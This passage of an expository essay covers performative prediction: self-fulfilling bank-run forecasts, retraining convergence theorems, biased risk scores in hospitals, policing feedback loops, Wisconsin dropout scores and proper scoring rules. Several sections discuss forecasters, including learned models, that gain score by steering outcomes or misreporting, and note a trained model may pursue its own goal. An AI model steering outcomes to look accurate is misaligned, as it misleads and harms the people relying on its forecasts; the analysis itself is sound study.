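If the algorithm accounted for the forecast's influence, the slope of the expected loss would be 2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p). At 0.75 the second term is −0.3, so a higher forecast would reduce the loss further, and the expected loss is lowest at a forecast of 1, meaning that a run is certain. The stop-gradient removes this term, so training stays at 0.75.

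*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Johannes Treutlein, Rubi Hudson and their co-authors, extends the result to other proper scoring rules. For a smooth rule, the slope of the score with the outcome held constant is g′(p)(f(p) − p), where the factor g′(p) depends on the rule and is 2 for squared error and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the logarithmic score. As long as g′(p) isn't zero, the rule affects the size of the steps but not where they stop.

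The same holds on average if the algorithm updates after every outcome. But this depends on how the algorithm uses the scores. One that tries many forecasts, records each one's average score and picks the best will find the forecast with the best expected score instead of a fixed point. A search over learning algorithms that ranks them by total loss can also favour those that steer outcomes, much as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), the paper that grew out of this work, adds that learning may fail to converge and that the trained model may still pursue a goal of its own.

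The essay also considers forecasters who do try to maximise their scores but each have little influence. In its model, a prediction market publishes a weighted average of the traders' forecasts and scores each trader separately. A trader with weight w gets the full benefit of an accurate forecast, but changing that forecast by one unit moves the published average by only w. Under squared error, the trader's equilibrium forecast p differs from the true probability by at most w|f′||2p − 1|/2. With the bank's slope of 0.6 and one per cent of the weight, that is at most 0.3 percentage points. If every trader has a small weight, the published average is close to a fixed point. A trader with a large weight can move it away from the fixed point, in which case the small traders' forecasts are more accurate than the market's.

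### Stable models and optimal models

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give a general framework for the retraining loop. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. In their opening example, a bank charges loan applicants more interest if a model rates them as likely to default, and the higher payments make default more likely.

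Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ), like D(h) earlier, for the distribution of data that its deployment produces. This distribution map plays the part of the response function f, but it can also describe changes in people's features, such as the number of credit lines they hold. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

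A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, where each model is evaluated on the data that its own deployment produces. A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss when all are evaluated on data from D(θ*). Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged.

The paper's example of a biased coin shows the difference. Coins of one type land heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2p when the published forecast is p. If they always behaved as they do under an uninformative forecast of 0.5, the correct forecast would be 0.7. The stable forecast is 0.75, since publishing it makes the true probability 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.75. The optimal forecast is about 0.83, although publishing it raises the true probability only to about 0.77. That forecast is too high, but it makes the outcome more predictable, and the average squared error falls from 0.1875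 at the stable forecast to 0.1833.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Developers can test a model for stability by refitting it on the data it produced and seeing whether it changes, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026). To confirm that the model is optimal, they would have to know how each alternative model would have performed on the data that it would itself have produced.

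### When retraining converges

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which repeated refitting leads to a single stable model. The theorem uses three constants, and its proof traces how switching from one model to another carries through the retraining loop.

Suppose two models are a distance d apart. The map D is ε-sensitive if the data distributions they produce differ by at most εd in earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The loss is jointly smooth with constant β if changing the data by εd changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Joint smoothness also limits how quickly the slope changes with the parameters. The loss is strongly convex with constant γ if its curvature is at least γ everywhere, so the change in slope moves the best fit by at most βεd/γ.

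If ε is less than γ/β, refitting brings any two models closer together. Retraining therefore converges to the stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ.

For the bank's squared error, β and γ are both 2. The earth mover's distance between two distributions of a yes-or-no outcome is the difference in the probability of a yes, so ε is 0.6, the slope of f. This is below γ/β = 1, and the guaranteed factor of 0.6 matches the table exactly. With a self-defeating response of slope −0.6, retraining would also converge, but the forecasts would alternate above and below the correct one.

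The paper proves a similar theorem for developers who take only one gradient step per deployment. This theorem requires a weaker response, with ε below 0.5 for a loss like the bank's. The bank doesn't meet that condition, but small steps still bring its forecast to 0.75, so training can succeed even when the condition isn't met.

None of the conditions for full refitting can be dropped, because for each one Perdomo and colleagues construct a case where the others hold and retraining never converges. Strong convexity is the least obvious requirement. Suppose θ can be anything from −1 to 1, the outcome is y = εθ with ε > 0, and the loss is yθ, which is convex in θ but not strongly convex. If θ is positive, then y is positive and the best fit is −1. That makes y negative, so the next best fit is 1. Retraining keeps alternating between −1 and 1 however small ε is, even though θ = 0 is stable.

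The paper also shows that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. Retraining therefore comes close to the lowest possible loss when the response is weak. For the bank, however, this limit is 0.6 on a scale that runs only from 0 to 1. The actual distance is 0.25, from the stable forecast of 0.75 to the optimal forecast of 1.

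### Steeper responses

Now suppose depositors ignore low forecasts but panic at moderate ones. The probability of a run is 0.1 for any published forecast up to 0.3, then rises in a straight line to 0.9 at a forecast of 0.7, and stays there. The slope in the middle is 2, so the theorem no longer applies. Only the forecasts 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are correct once published.

A forecaster who starts at 0.49 publishes 0.48, 0.46, 0.42, 0.34, 0.18 and then 0.1 over six refits. One who starts at 0.51 reaches 0.9 after the same number. A difference of two percentage points in the first forecast therefore determines whether 100 or 900 banks in a thousand suffer runs. The average squared error is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so a forecaster judged by it has no reason to prefer the outcome with fewer runs. A forecast of 0.5 would also stay the same after refitting, but any slight deviation from it grows with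 each refit.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a similar problem, in which a model's forecast of falling share prices makes people sell. The paper argues that bad fixed points could remain even if people refused to act on predictions of disaster, because people would then favour futures that look good to them, whether or not those futures are good. People may also bring about a bad outcome because acting on the prediction is rational for each of them. For example, a depositor who expects others to withdraw their money has good reason to withdraw too.

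Forecasts oscillate if the response is reversed, so that a higher published probability makes a run less likely. Suppose the government is more likely to rescue a bank when the published probability of a run is higher. The true probability of a run is 0.9 for forecasts up to 0.3, falls in a straight line to 0.1 at a forecast of 0.7, and stays at 0.1 for higher forecasts. The only correct forecast is then 0.5. A forecaster who starts at 0.49 and retrains each year on the previous year's records next publishes 0.52, 0.46, 0.58, 0.34 and 0.82, and then alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 indefinitely. During this alternation, each forecast exactly fits the previous year's records but misses the current year's true probability by 0.8.

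Smaller updates solve this problem. With α = 0.1, each step removes 60 per cent of a small error around 0.5, so the forecasts converge. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* shows that full refitting converges from near a fixed point if the slope of f there is between −1 and 1, while sufficiently small gradient steps only need the slope to be below 1. Small steps can therefore make forecasts converge even when the response is strongly self-defeating, but they can't keep a forecast near 0.5 when depositors panic, because the slope there is 2.

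### A predictor that believes the outcomes are fixed

The bank forecaster discards old records at every refit. A Bayesian predictor, such as Solomonoff induction, instead reweights its hypotheses after every outcome. It can still drift towards a self-fulfilling prediction, even if none of its hypotheses includes an effect of predictions on outcomes.

Suppose every round ends in outcome A or outcome B. Under each of the predictor's hypotheses, A occurs with some fixed frequency, whatever anyone predicts. The predictor announces one outcome per round, drawn at random according to its current beliefs. In reality, announcing A makes A happen 99 per cent of the time, while announcing B always makes B happen.

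If the predictor announces A in a share q of rounds, A happens in a share of only 0.99q. The predictor sees this slightly lower frequency in the records, so it lowers its estimate and announces A less often. This decline stops only at zero. As long as the predictor starts with some weight on every range of frequencies, it eventually announces B almost every time.

The predictor settles on outcome B because a prediction of B, once announced, comes true more reliably, although nothing in this process aims to influence the world. In the earlier example with pairs of events, the manipulative program lost weight because it got no credit for making the later event easy to predict. Here the announcement changes the outcome that the predictor then learns from, so a self-fulfilling belief produces evidence that supports it.

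This long-run result can take an extremely long time to appear. The predictor's estimate roughly follows the average of all past outcomes, so each new round changes it less than the one before. After t rounds, the share of A announcements shrinks only in proportion to t^−0.01, so halving it takes about 2^100 times as many rounds. If announcing A made A happen only half the time, halving the share would take four times as many. So when two prophecies are almost equally reliable, luck in the early rounds matters much more than the long-run drift.

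Keeping old records also slows the bank forecaster's approach to 0.75. After nine refits, the forecast is 0.746 if each refit uses only the latest year, but 0.574 if each refit averages all the years equally, including one from before publication. The second forecast still approaches 0.75, but so slowly that someone watching for a few years might not notice where it is heading.

### Accurate forecasts with a high loss

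The 2020 theorem excludes sudden jumps in the response, although they are common. For example, school counsellors may give extra attention to pupils whose predicted score falls below a threshold, so a tiny change in the score can change how a pupil is treated. Perdomo's 2025 theorem covers such cases, where the prediction about a pupil influences that pupil's own outcome.

His method runs an online forecasting algorithm for many rounds and keeps the prediction rule from each one. For each new case, it picks one of these rules at random and publishes that rule's forecast. A test of accuracy is a function c(x, p) of a person's features x and the forecast p, and the predictor passes if the average of c(x, p)(y − p) is close to zero, where y is the outcome. With more rounds, the remaining error shrinks as fast as it would if the forecasts did not affect outcomes.

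Perdomo also shows that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, a predictor that passes a suitable set of these tests is stable. Passing means that comparisons of loss on the data give the same result as if the outcomes had been drawn from the predictor's own forecasts. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so no other forecasts would have a lower average loss on outcomes drawn that way, and no rival predictor has a lower loss on the actual data.

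His case of a predictor that passes the tests but has a high loss, mentioned earlier, needs only a very slight influence. If the published forecast p is 0.5 or less, the probability of the event is p + 0.01, and if p is higher, the probability is p − 0.01. The stable predictor switches at random between 0.5 and a forecast just above it. Its loss is about 0.25, the same as for guessing coin tosses. Always publishing 0 or always publishing 1 would have a loss of only 0.01.

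Ordinary retraining also does badly here. A forecaster who starts at 0 sees the event one per cent of the time, publishes 0.01, then sees it two per cent of the time, and so on. After 50 refits the forecast reaches 0.5, then alternates between 0.51 and 0.50. The loss rises from 0.01 to about 0.25, even though every refit was the best fit to the latest data. For the bank, retraining reduced the loss while making runs more common, but here it increases the loss, so a developer can't assume that repeated refitting will at least improve accuracy.

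When Perdomo calls such predictions undesirable, he is judging their predictive accuracy. This standard is narrow because forecasts of 0 and 1 have the same low loss but opposite effects. If the event were a bank run, a forecast of 0 would nearly eliminate runs and a forecast of 1 would make them almost universal. He notes that a loss function can also include a preference for particular outcomes, but someone then has to decide which outcomes to prefer.

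### How far the assumptions hold

Researchers know much more about how retraining behaves under an assumed response to predictions than about how people actually respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how real data change across a range of deployed models. An experiment would reveal responses only to the models actually deployed, and collecting the data could be expensive or unethical. They mention two studies with real data from settings where predictions change outcomes but not features, though neither dataset is public.

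Most experiments therefore add an invented response to a fixed dataset. Perdomo and colleagues did this with credit records. Each simulated applicant tried to appear less likely to default by changing features such as the number of open credit lines, in proportion to their weights in the model. Such simulations can test whether an algorithm works under a given response, but not whether real applicants respond that way.

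The basic theory also assumes that people finish adapting before the developers collect new data. Drivers may adapt to a navigation system within hours, but loan applicants may take years to learn what improves their scores. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe "stateful" versions of the theory, where the new data also depend on the previous data. If each year's rate of bank runs is the average of the previous year's rate and the response to the new forecast, the correct forecast is still 0.75, but the forecaster needs ten refits instead of five to get within 0.05 of it. Researchers have also proved convergence for stateful settings, under similar conditions on the loss and the response.

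Another doubtful assumption is that people respond to a model's parameters, which they rarely see. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) assumes instead that the data depend on the model's predictions. This also makes the theory more relevant to neural networks, because the loss must be strongly convex in the predictions rather than in the parameters. Squared error meets this condition however complicated the network is. Other researchers drop convexity altogether, but can then guarantee only that training reaches a point where the gradient, computed with the data distribution held fixed, is small. The model at that point may not be stable.

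Retraining also needs a lot of data. Perdomo and colleagues' finite-sample guarantee requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features, and developers must collect a new sample after every deployment. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider repeated refitting practical only when samples are easy to get, for example from a simulation. But a developer with a good simulation already has a model of how predictions change outcomes, and could use it to look for an optimal predictive model directly.

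Some outcomes arrive late or are never observed. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Fybish and Susnjak treat this as a feedback loop in its own right, because the model's past decisions determine which cases appear in its later training data. Refitting the model only to approved loans doesn't show how the whole population would respond, even if the model fits those loans perfectly.

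Most of the theory also assumes a single model, but borrowers often deal with several banks. If each bank retrains on a population that responds to all the banks' models, a bank's data can change even when its own model doesn't. Kehrenberg and colleagues report convergence results for several such settings, but in one analysis they report, competing models that share a population can behave chaotically.

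## Risk scores in hospitals and policing

Hospitals, police forces and schools use risk scores to decide who gets scarce help or attention. Developers fit a score to past records, where each outcome partly reflects what doctors, officers or teachers did at the time. Once staff act on the score, they treat people differently from how they did in those records, so the score can mislead from its first day in use, before any retraining.

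### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below that of pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often sought care sooner.

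The rule correctly described who died under the care that hospitals gave at the time. But to decide whom to send home, a hospital needs to know who would die without that care, and that risk was much higher for patients with asthma.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method whose weights people can read. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers still chose logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight. The networks had surely learned the pattern too, and nobody could tell what similar patterns they contained.

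Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. It had a slightly higher AUC than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843) and also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. Testing the model on patients left out of training doesn't expose the problem, because those patients received the same kind of care. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) notes that such a model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

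This evidence comes from past records. Nobody used the neural networks on patients, so the harm they might have done is inferred. Suppose that 5 per cent of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20 per cent die at home, and that a hospital admits anyone with a predicted risk above 10 per cent. The first model predicts 5 per cent, so the hospital sends these patients home and 20 per cent die. If the model were retrained on those deaths, the hospital would admit asthma patients again and deaths would fall back to 5 per cent. Retraining on the new records would then lead the hospital to send them home again. In practice, doctors would probably overrule the score before this cycle went far.

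### A harmful model whose accuracy improves

In the pneumonia case, the extra deaths would at least contradict the low risk scores. Zezulka and Genin (2025) regard mistaken decisions based on high-risk scores as more insidious in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, because the bad outcome seems to confirm the prediction.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A cancer centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects, so it reserves the treatment for patients with the longest survival predicted by a model. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond to it better than slow-growing ones do.

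Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and the centre used to treat everyone. The model correctly learns each group's six-month survival rate from the records of that period, and the centre now treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50 per cent.

| Tumour | Predicted survival | Survivors before | Survivors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
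| Fast-growing | 40% | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

In this example, radiotherapy doubles survival for fast-growing tumours and doesn't affect it for slow-growing ones. The new policy therefore causes 20 more deaths, but the AUC rises. When a model gives only two scores, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of non-survivors who had the lower one. Both shares were 60 per cent before the change, so the AUC was 0.60. Afterwards, 60 of the 80 survivors had the higher score and 80 of the 120 non-survivors had the lower one, so the AUC is 0.71. Anyone monitoring only the AUC would conclude that the model worked better in use than in development.

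Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a result for a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Under the new policy, doctors treat only the group with the higher predicted chance of the outcome. If treatment never makes that outcome less likely, the AUC stays the same or rises, because the gap between the groups' outcome rates cannot shrink. This holds however accurate the model was before deployment.

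A beneficial policy can also lower a model's AUC. Suppose a model classifies 100 patients as high-risk and 100 as low-risk. Without treatment, 40 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients would have heart attacks. Doctors treat the high-risk group, and its heart attacks fall to 15. Total heart attacks fall from 50 to 25, but the AUC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.56. If the hospital withdrew the model because of its lower AUC, the total would return to 50.

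How to interpret a change in AUC therefore depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues set out the possibilities, again for the simple setting:

| Patients treated under the score | Patients treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | None | Harm | Benefit |
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | All | Benefit | Harm |
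| Those likely to have a good outcome | None | Benefit | Harm |
| Those likely to have a good outcome | All | Harm | Benefit |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran a numerical experiment with many invented combinations of risk and treatment effect. Some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment helped on average. Harmful policies also kept the AUC stable or raised it in cases where the treatment's effect didn't differ strongly between the groups. The problem therefore doesn't require extreme assumptions, but the experiment can't measure how often it occurs in hospitals. Doctors use scores in a similar way for small-cell lung cancer, to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook, but the paper presents no evidence that this practice has harmed anyone.

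### Calibration before and after deployment

Another common check is calibration, which compares predicted and actual frequencies. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40 per cent of patients with a predicted 40 per cent chance of survival do survive. The cancer centre's model would fail this check, because only 20 per cent of such patients now survive. But the model in the heart-attack example would also fail, even though the treatment worked. Poor calibration shows that outcomes differ from the forecasts, but not whether the score made them better or worse.

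Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. Suppose 40 per cent of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive both before and after deployment. If the centre still treats them as it did before, the model hasn't changed their care. If it now treats them differently, their unchanged survival rate shows that the treatment doesn't affect it. The same reasoning applies to the other group.

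This conclusion applies only to the outcome the model predicts. The cancer centre wanted to avoid side effects, and it could have done so without loss of life by no longer giving radiotherapy to patients with slow-growing tumours. A model that led the centre to do this would be useful even though it stayed calibrated for survival.

The theorem also depends on the two groups having different scores. A model with more features may give the same score to patients who respond differently to treatment. If the centre stops treating them, survival might fall from 40 to 30 per cent in one half and rise from 40 to 50 per cent in the other. The model would remain calibrated because the changes cancel out, but half of those patients would be worse off.

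Retraining can also hide the harm. If the cancer centre refits its model to the new records, the predicted survival for fast-growing tumours becomes 20 per cent. This restores the model's calibration and gives it an AUC of 0.71, but patients who would benefit from radiotherapy still don't get it. The model is stable in the sense used in the theory of repeated retraining.

A score can stay accurate without retraining if the harmful practice predates it. Zezulka and Genin give an example from Swiss employment records. Workers at high risk of long-term unemployment were less likely to get places on the most effective training programmes, although training tended to help them more than other workers. A model fitted to these records predicts poor results for high-risk workers. If caseworkers deny them places because of the score, they continue the old practice and the predictions remain correct.

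### Patrols and recorded crime

A treatment changes a patient's outcome, but a patrol can change crime records even if it has no effect on crime, because police discover some crimes only by being there. If a model is trained on those discoveries and police follow its forecasts back to the same places, its later data depend on its earlier forecasts.

PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other US cities have used, adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate of crime in the same area. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and compared its predictions with their own estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health data.

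According to the technology news outlet The Markup (2021), the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Lum and Isaac also simulated what would happen if extra patrols discovered more crime and the algorithm learned from it. Its predictions then moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use, and the algorithm kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods.

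The loop in the simulation needs only the locations of past records. It can therefore arise even though, as PredPol has pointed out in reply to critics, the algorithm doesn't use data on race. Lum says in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were crime reports, in answer to the objection that PredPol learns from crime reports rather than arrests.

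The study was a simulation and, as The Markup points out, involved no predictions that PredPol had supplied to police. As of 2021, there were few independent reviews of such software because the companies had not released their raw data.

### An officer and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves why the loop occurs in a simplified model. One officer patrols two areas, A and B. An urn contains a ball for every recorded crime, coloured by area. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, patrols the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. In this model, patrols are correctly distributed if each area's share of patrols matches its share of crime.

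If the officer is equally likely to discover a crime in either area, the correct split is half and half, but the urn does not tend towards it. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of patrols in A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Chance discoveries in the first few days have a lasting effect because they influence where the officer looks next.

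If the rates differ even slightly, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the area with more crime. If the chance of discovering a crime is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, then with equal patrols B would produce 0.11/(0.10 + 0.11), or 52.4 per cent, of the new records, which is also the correct share of patrols. But once B receives 52.4 per cent of patrols, it produces 54.8 per cent of the new records, because it now has both more crime and more patrols. B's share of new records stays above its share of patrols, so its share of patrols keeps rising until B receives them all.

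The theorem doesn't give the speed of this process, which can be extremely slow. With these rates and an equal start, and ignoring chance, B's share of patrols reaches 90 per cent only after A's records have grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Patrols can shift much faster if the model discards old records. To represent PredPol's reliance on recent data, Ensign and colleagues also simulated an urn in which each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing every day. With the Oakland data, patrols converged on one area within 1,000 simulated days.

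Their data also show how far records can differ from estimated crime. The Oakland area with the most recorded drug crimes had 609, while one they chose at random had 7. Yet their estimates of daily drug-use incidents, which they took as the true rates, were 3.69 and 2.36. Based on those rates, the first area should have received 61 per cent of the patrols between the two, but allocating patrols by the initial records would have given it almost 99 per cent.

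Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can report a crime even when no officer is there. In the urn with crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, giving reported and discovered crimes equal weight lowers B's long-run share of patrols from 100 per cent to 53.6 per cent. That is close to the correct 52.4 per cent, but it depends on residents reporting crime at the same rate in both areas. For crimes that people seldom report, most records would still come from patrols.

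### Correcting for where police looked

Ensign and colleagues' correction discards a larger share of the records from areas that police patrol more often. After discovering a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the record only if this ball has the other area's colour. If A receives 90 per cent of patrols, the officer discards 90 per cent of the records from A and 10 per cent of those from B.

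To see why this works, let x be the share of patrols in A, and let a and b be the chances of discovering a crime on a visit to A and on a visit to B. The chance of adding a ball on a given day is then x × a × (1 − x) for A and (1 − x) × b × x for B. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so new records arrive in the ratio a to b, whatever the current split of patrols.

A police force could apply this correction to the data it gives PredPol without changing the software. In 300 simulated one-year runs for each pair of areas, the uncorrected program's patrol shares varied widely and did not settle at the correct level. With the correction, the shares were still noisy but fluctuated around that level. Some of this noise is probably due to the correction discarding data. When one of two areas with equal crime receives 90 per cent of patrols, the correction keeps only 18 per cent of the discovered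 crimes.

The proof assumes that an officer in an area discovers crime at its true rate. If officers stop people more readily in one area, that area will produce more records per patrol even when crime is equal. The correction would then learn the wrong ratio. The urn model also leaves out any effect of patrols on crime.

### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that scored middle-school pupils on their chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023; published in conference proceedings in 2025) measured the system's effects using scores and outcomes for about 215,000 pupils.

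The system sorted pupils well. Nearly 97 per cent of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of those labelled moderate-risk and under 70 per cent of those labelled high-risk. The department advised schools to help the high-risk group first. If the help worked, some pupils labelled high-risk would graduate on time because of it, as the system's designers intended, and the label would predict less accurately.

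To estimate the label's effect, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues compared pupils just above and just below the cutoff between moderate and high risk. These pupils had nearly identical scores, so any sudden difference in their graduation rates would probably come from the label. The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The moderate-risk label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points compared with the low-risk label (−2.7 to 7.1).

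These results don't establish whether the scores changed anything. An effect of 5 points would be substantial, roughly the graduation gap between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. The method also measures effects only near the cutoffs, so it can't show whether the label helped pupils with much lower scores.

One plausible reason for a small effect is that a score does nothing until someone acts on it. About two-thirds of districts regularly used the system, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools had no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores. There was also no systematic record of what schools did for the pupils.

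Randomised trials of other early warning systems also found little change. In one trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, the systems slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no detectable effect on the other outcomes, such as suspensions and low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Schools in the larger trial struggled to put the systems into practice, so the results may reflect how schools used the scores more than how well the scores predicted.

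Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also question whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. Among pupils at the same school, the available individual data, such as race, gender and test scores, were only weakly correlated with graduation. Ranking pupils by the characteristics of their school and district would have identified a group at least as suitable for help, so more accurate individual predictions might have added little.

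### What accuracy checks can detect

The Wisconsin system had an AUC of 0.80 in use, below the 0.86 that earlier work had predicted. Its scores also consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating. Both results could have occurred because schools successfully helped high-risk pupils, so that fewer dropped out than the model forecast. They could also have occurred because the model fitted later pupils badly.

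The size of the error suggests that help was not the main cause. Among pupils who graduated at a rate of 80 per cent, the average score was around 0.35 for White pupils and 0.6 for non-White pupils. These gaps of 45 and 20 percentage points seem too large to result from a label whose estimated effect was about 5 points. This judgement depends on the comparison around the cutoff, because the accuracy figures don't show what would have happened without the label.

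The check did reveal that if a school helped the pupils with the lowest scores first, White pupils would come ahead of non-White pupils who were just as likely to drop out. An accuracy check can find such ranking errors, as well as software faults and changes in the population, as long as someone records the outcomes reliably.

In policing, the records may not meet that condition. Once the urn sends every patrol to B, every crime the officer discovers is in B, so a forecast that the next discovered crime will be in B is always right, even though A has almost as much crime. Checking the forecast properly requires evidence that doesn't depend on patrols, such as the health data Lum and Isaac used.

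For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that randomly give some clinicians access to the score and then compare average patient outcomes between the two groups. They found that guidance from US and European medicines regulators focused mainly on monitoring predictive performance. Tracking patients' outcomes before and after deployment would help, but other changes in care over the same period could distort the comparison.

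Even a well-designed trial can't produce results until its outcomes are known. Wisconsin's model for 13- and 14-year-olds in 2020–21 was trained on data from pupils who had been in that year group no later than 2015–16, because the developers needed to know who had graduated. If the scores had reduced graduation rates, about five years could have passed before the first affected pupils appeared in the graduation figures.

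## Scoring forecasts for accuracy when the forecast changes the outcome

Accuracy figures from hospitals and schools are hard to interpret because they don't show what the predictions caused. Another problem arises when a forecaster, human or machine, chooses the forecast that will get the best accuracy score. If the forecast affects the outcome, the best-scoring forecast can be false and can make a bad outcome more common.

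### Why honesty pays when the outcome is fixed

A scoring rule converts a forecast and an outcome into a number. Some rules reward dishonesty even when the forecast has no influence on the outcome. Suppose a bank has a 35 per cent chance of a run and nobody will see the forecast. The loss is the absolute error |p − y|, where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. The honest forecast of 0.35 has an expected loss of 0.455, while a forecast of 0 has an expected loss of 0.35. Under this rule, a forecaster does best by rounding every probability to 0 or 1.

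Proper scoring rules don't have this flaw. If the true probability is q, the expected squared error of a forecast p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the term (p − q)², which is zero when p = q. A rule is strictly proper if the honest forecast scores better than any other, as it does here. The logarithmic loss, which developers use to train language models, is also strictly proper.

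All such rules share one shape, as Gneiting and Raftery showed in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2007). Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is q, with higher scores being better. The expected score of any forecast p is then

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where g is the slope of G. This is the straight line that touches the curve G at p. Because the curve bends upwards, each line lies below it everywhere except at the point of contact, so a forecaster does best by choosing the line that touches the curve at q.

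The same curvature in G lets an honest forecaster score better at some probabilities than at others. An honest forecaster has an average squared error of 0.25 on coin tosses but 0.09 on events with a probability of 0.9. A designer can't remove this difference without making G flat, and then every forecast would get the same score and forecasters would have no reason to be honest.

The difference is harmless as long as the forecaster can't affect q. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecaster has no such effect. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

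### The best-scoring forecast of a bank run

Now let the true probability depend on the published forecast, so that f(p) = a + bp. Putting f(p) in place of q gives an expected squared error of

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = a + (b − 2a)p + (1 − 2b)p².

In the running example, a is 0.3 and b is 0.6, so the middle term disappears and the expected loss is 0.3 − 0.2p². The loss falls as the forecast rises, so it is lowest when the forecaster announces that a run is certain. Runs then occur at 90 per cent of banks, and the loss is 0.10, compared with 0.1875 at the honest fixed point of 0.75.

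The announcement of certain failure is inaccurate, since one bank in ten survives. This error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the forecaster's loss, but the unpredictable part of the loss, f(p)(1 − f(p)), falls from 0.1875 to 0.09.

With calmer depositors, the same incentive reduces runs. If a is 0.1 and b is still 0.6, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.4p − 0.2p², which is lowest at a forecast of 0. Only 10 per cent of banks then suffer runs, against 25 per cent at the honest fixed point. Whether the incentive causes or prevents runs depends on which outcome the forecaster can make more predictable, not on anyone's welfare. When a is 0.2, forecasts of 0 and 1 score equally well. At 0.19 the best forecast is 0, and 19 per cent of banks suffer runs. At 0.21 the best forecast is 1, and 81 per cent do.

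Using a different proper scoring rule changes the numbers but doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. Under the logarithmic loss, a forecaster who calls a run certain suffers an infinite loss if the bank survives, so the best forecast for the original bank is about 0.95. That forecast leads to runs at about 87 per cent of such banks, and its expected loss is 0.43, compared with 0.56 at the honest fixed point.

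### How inaccurate the best forecast can be

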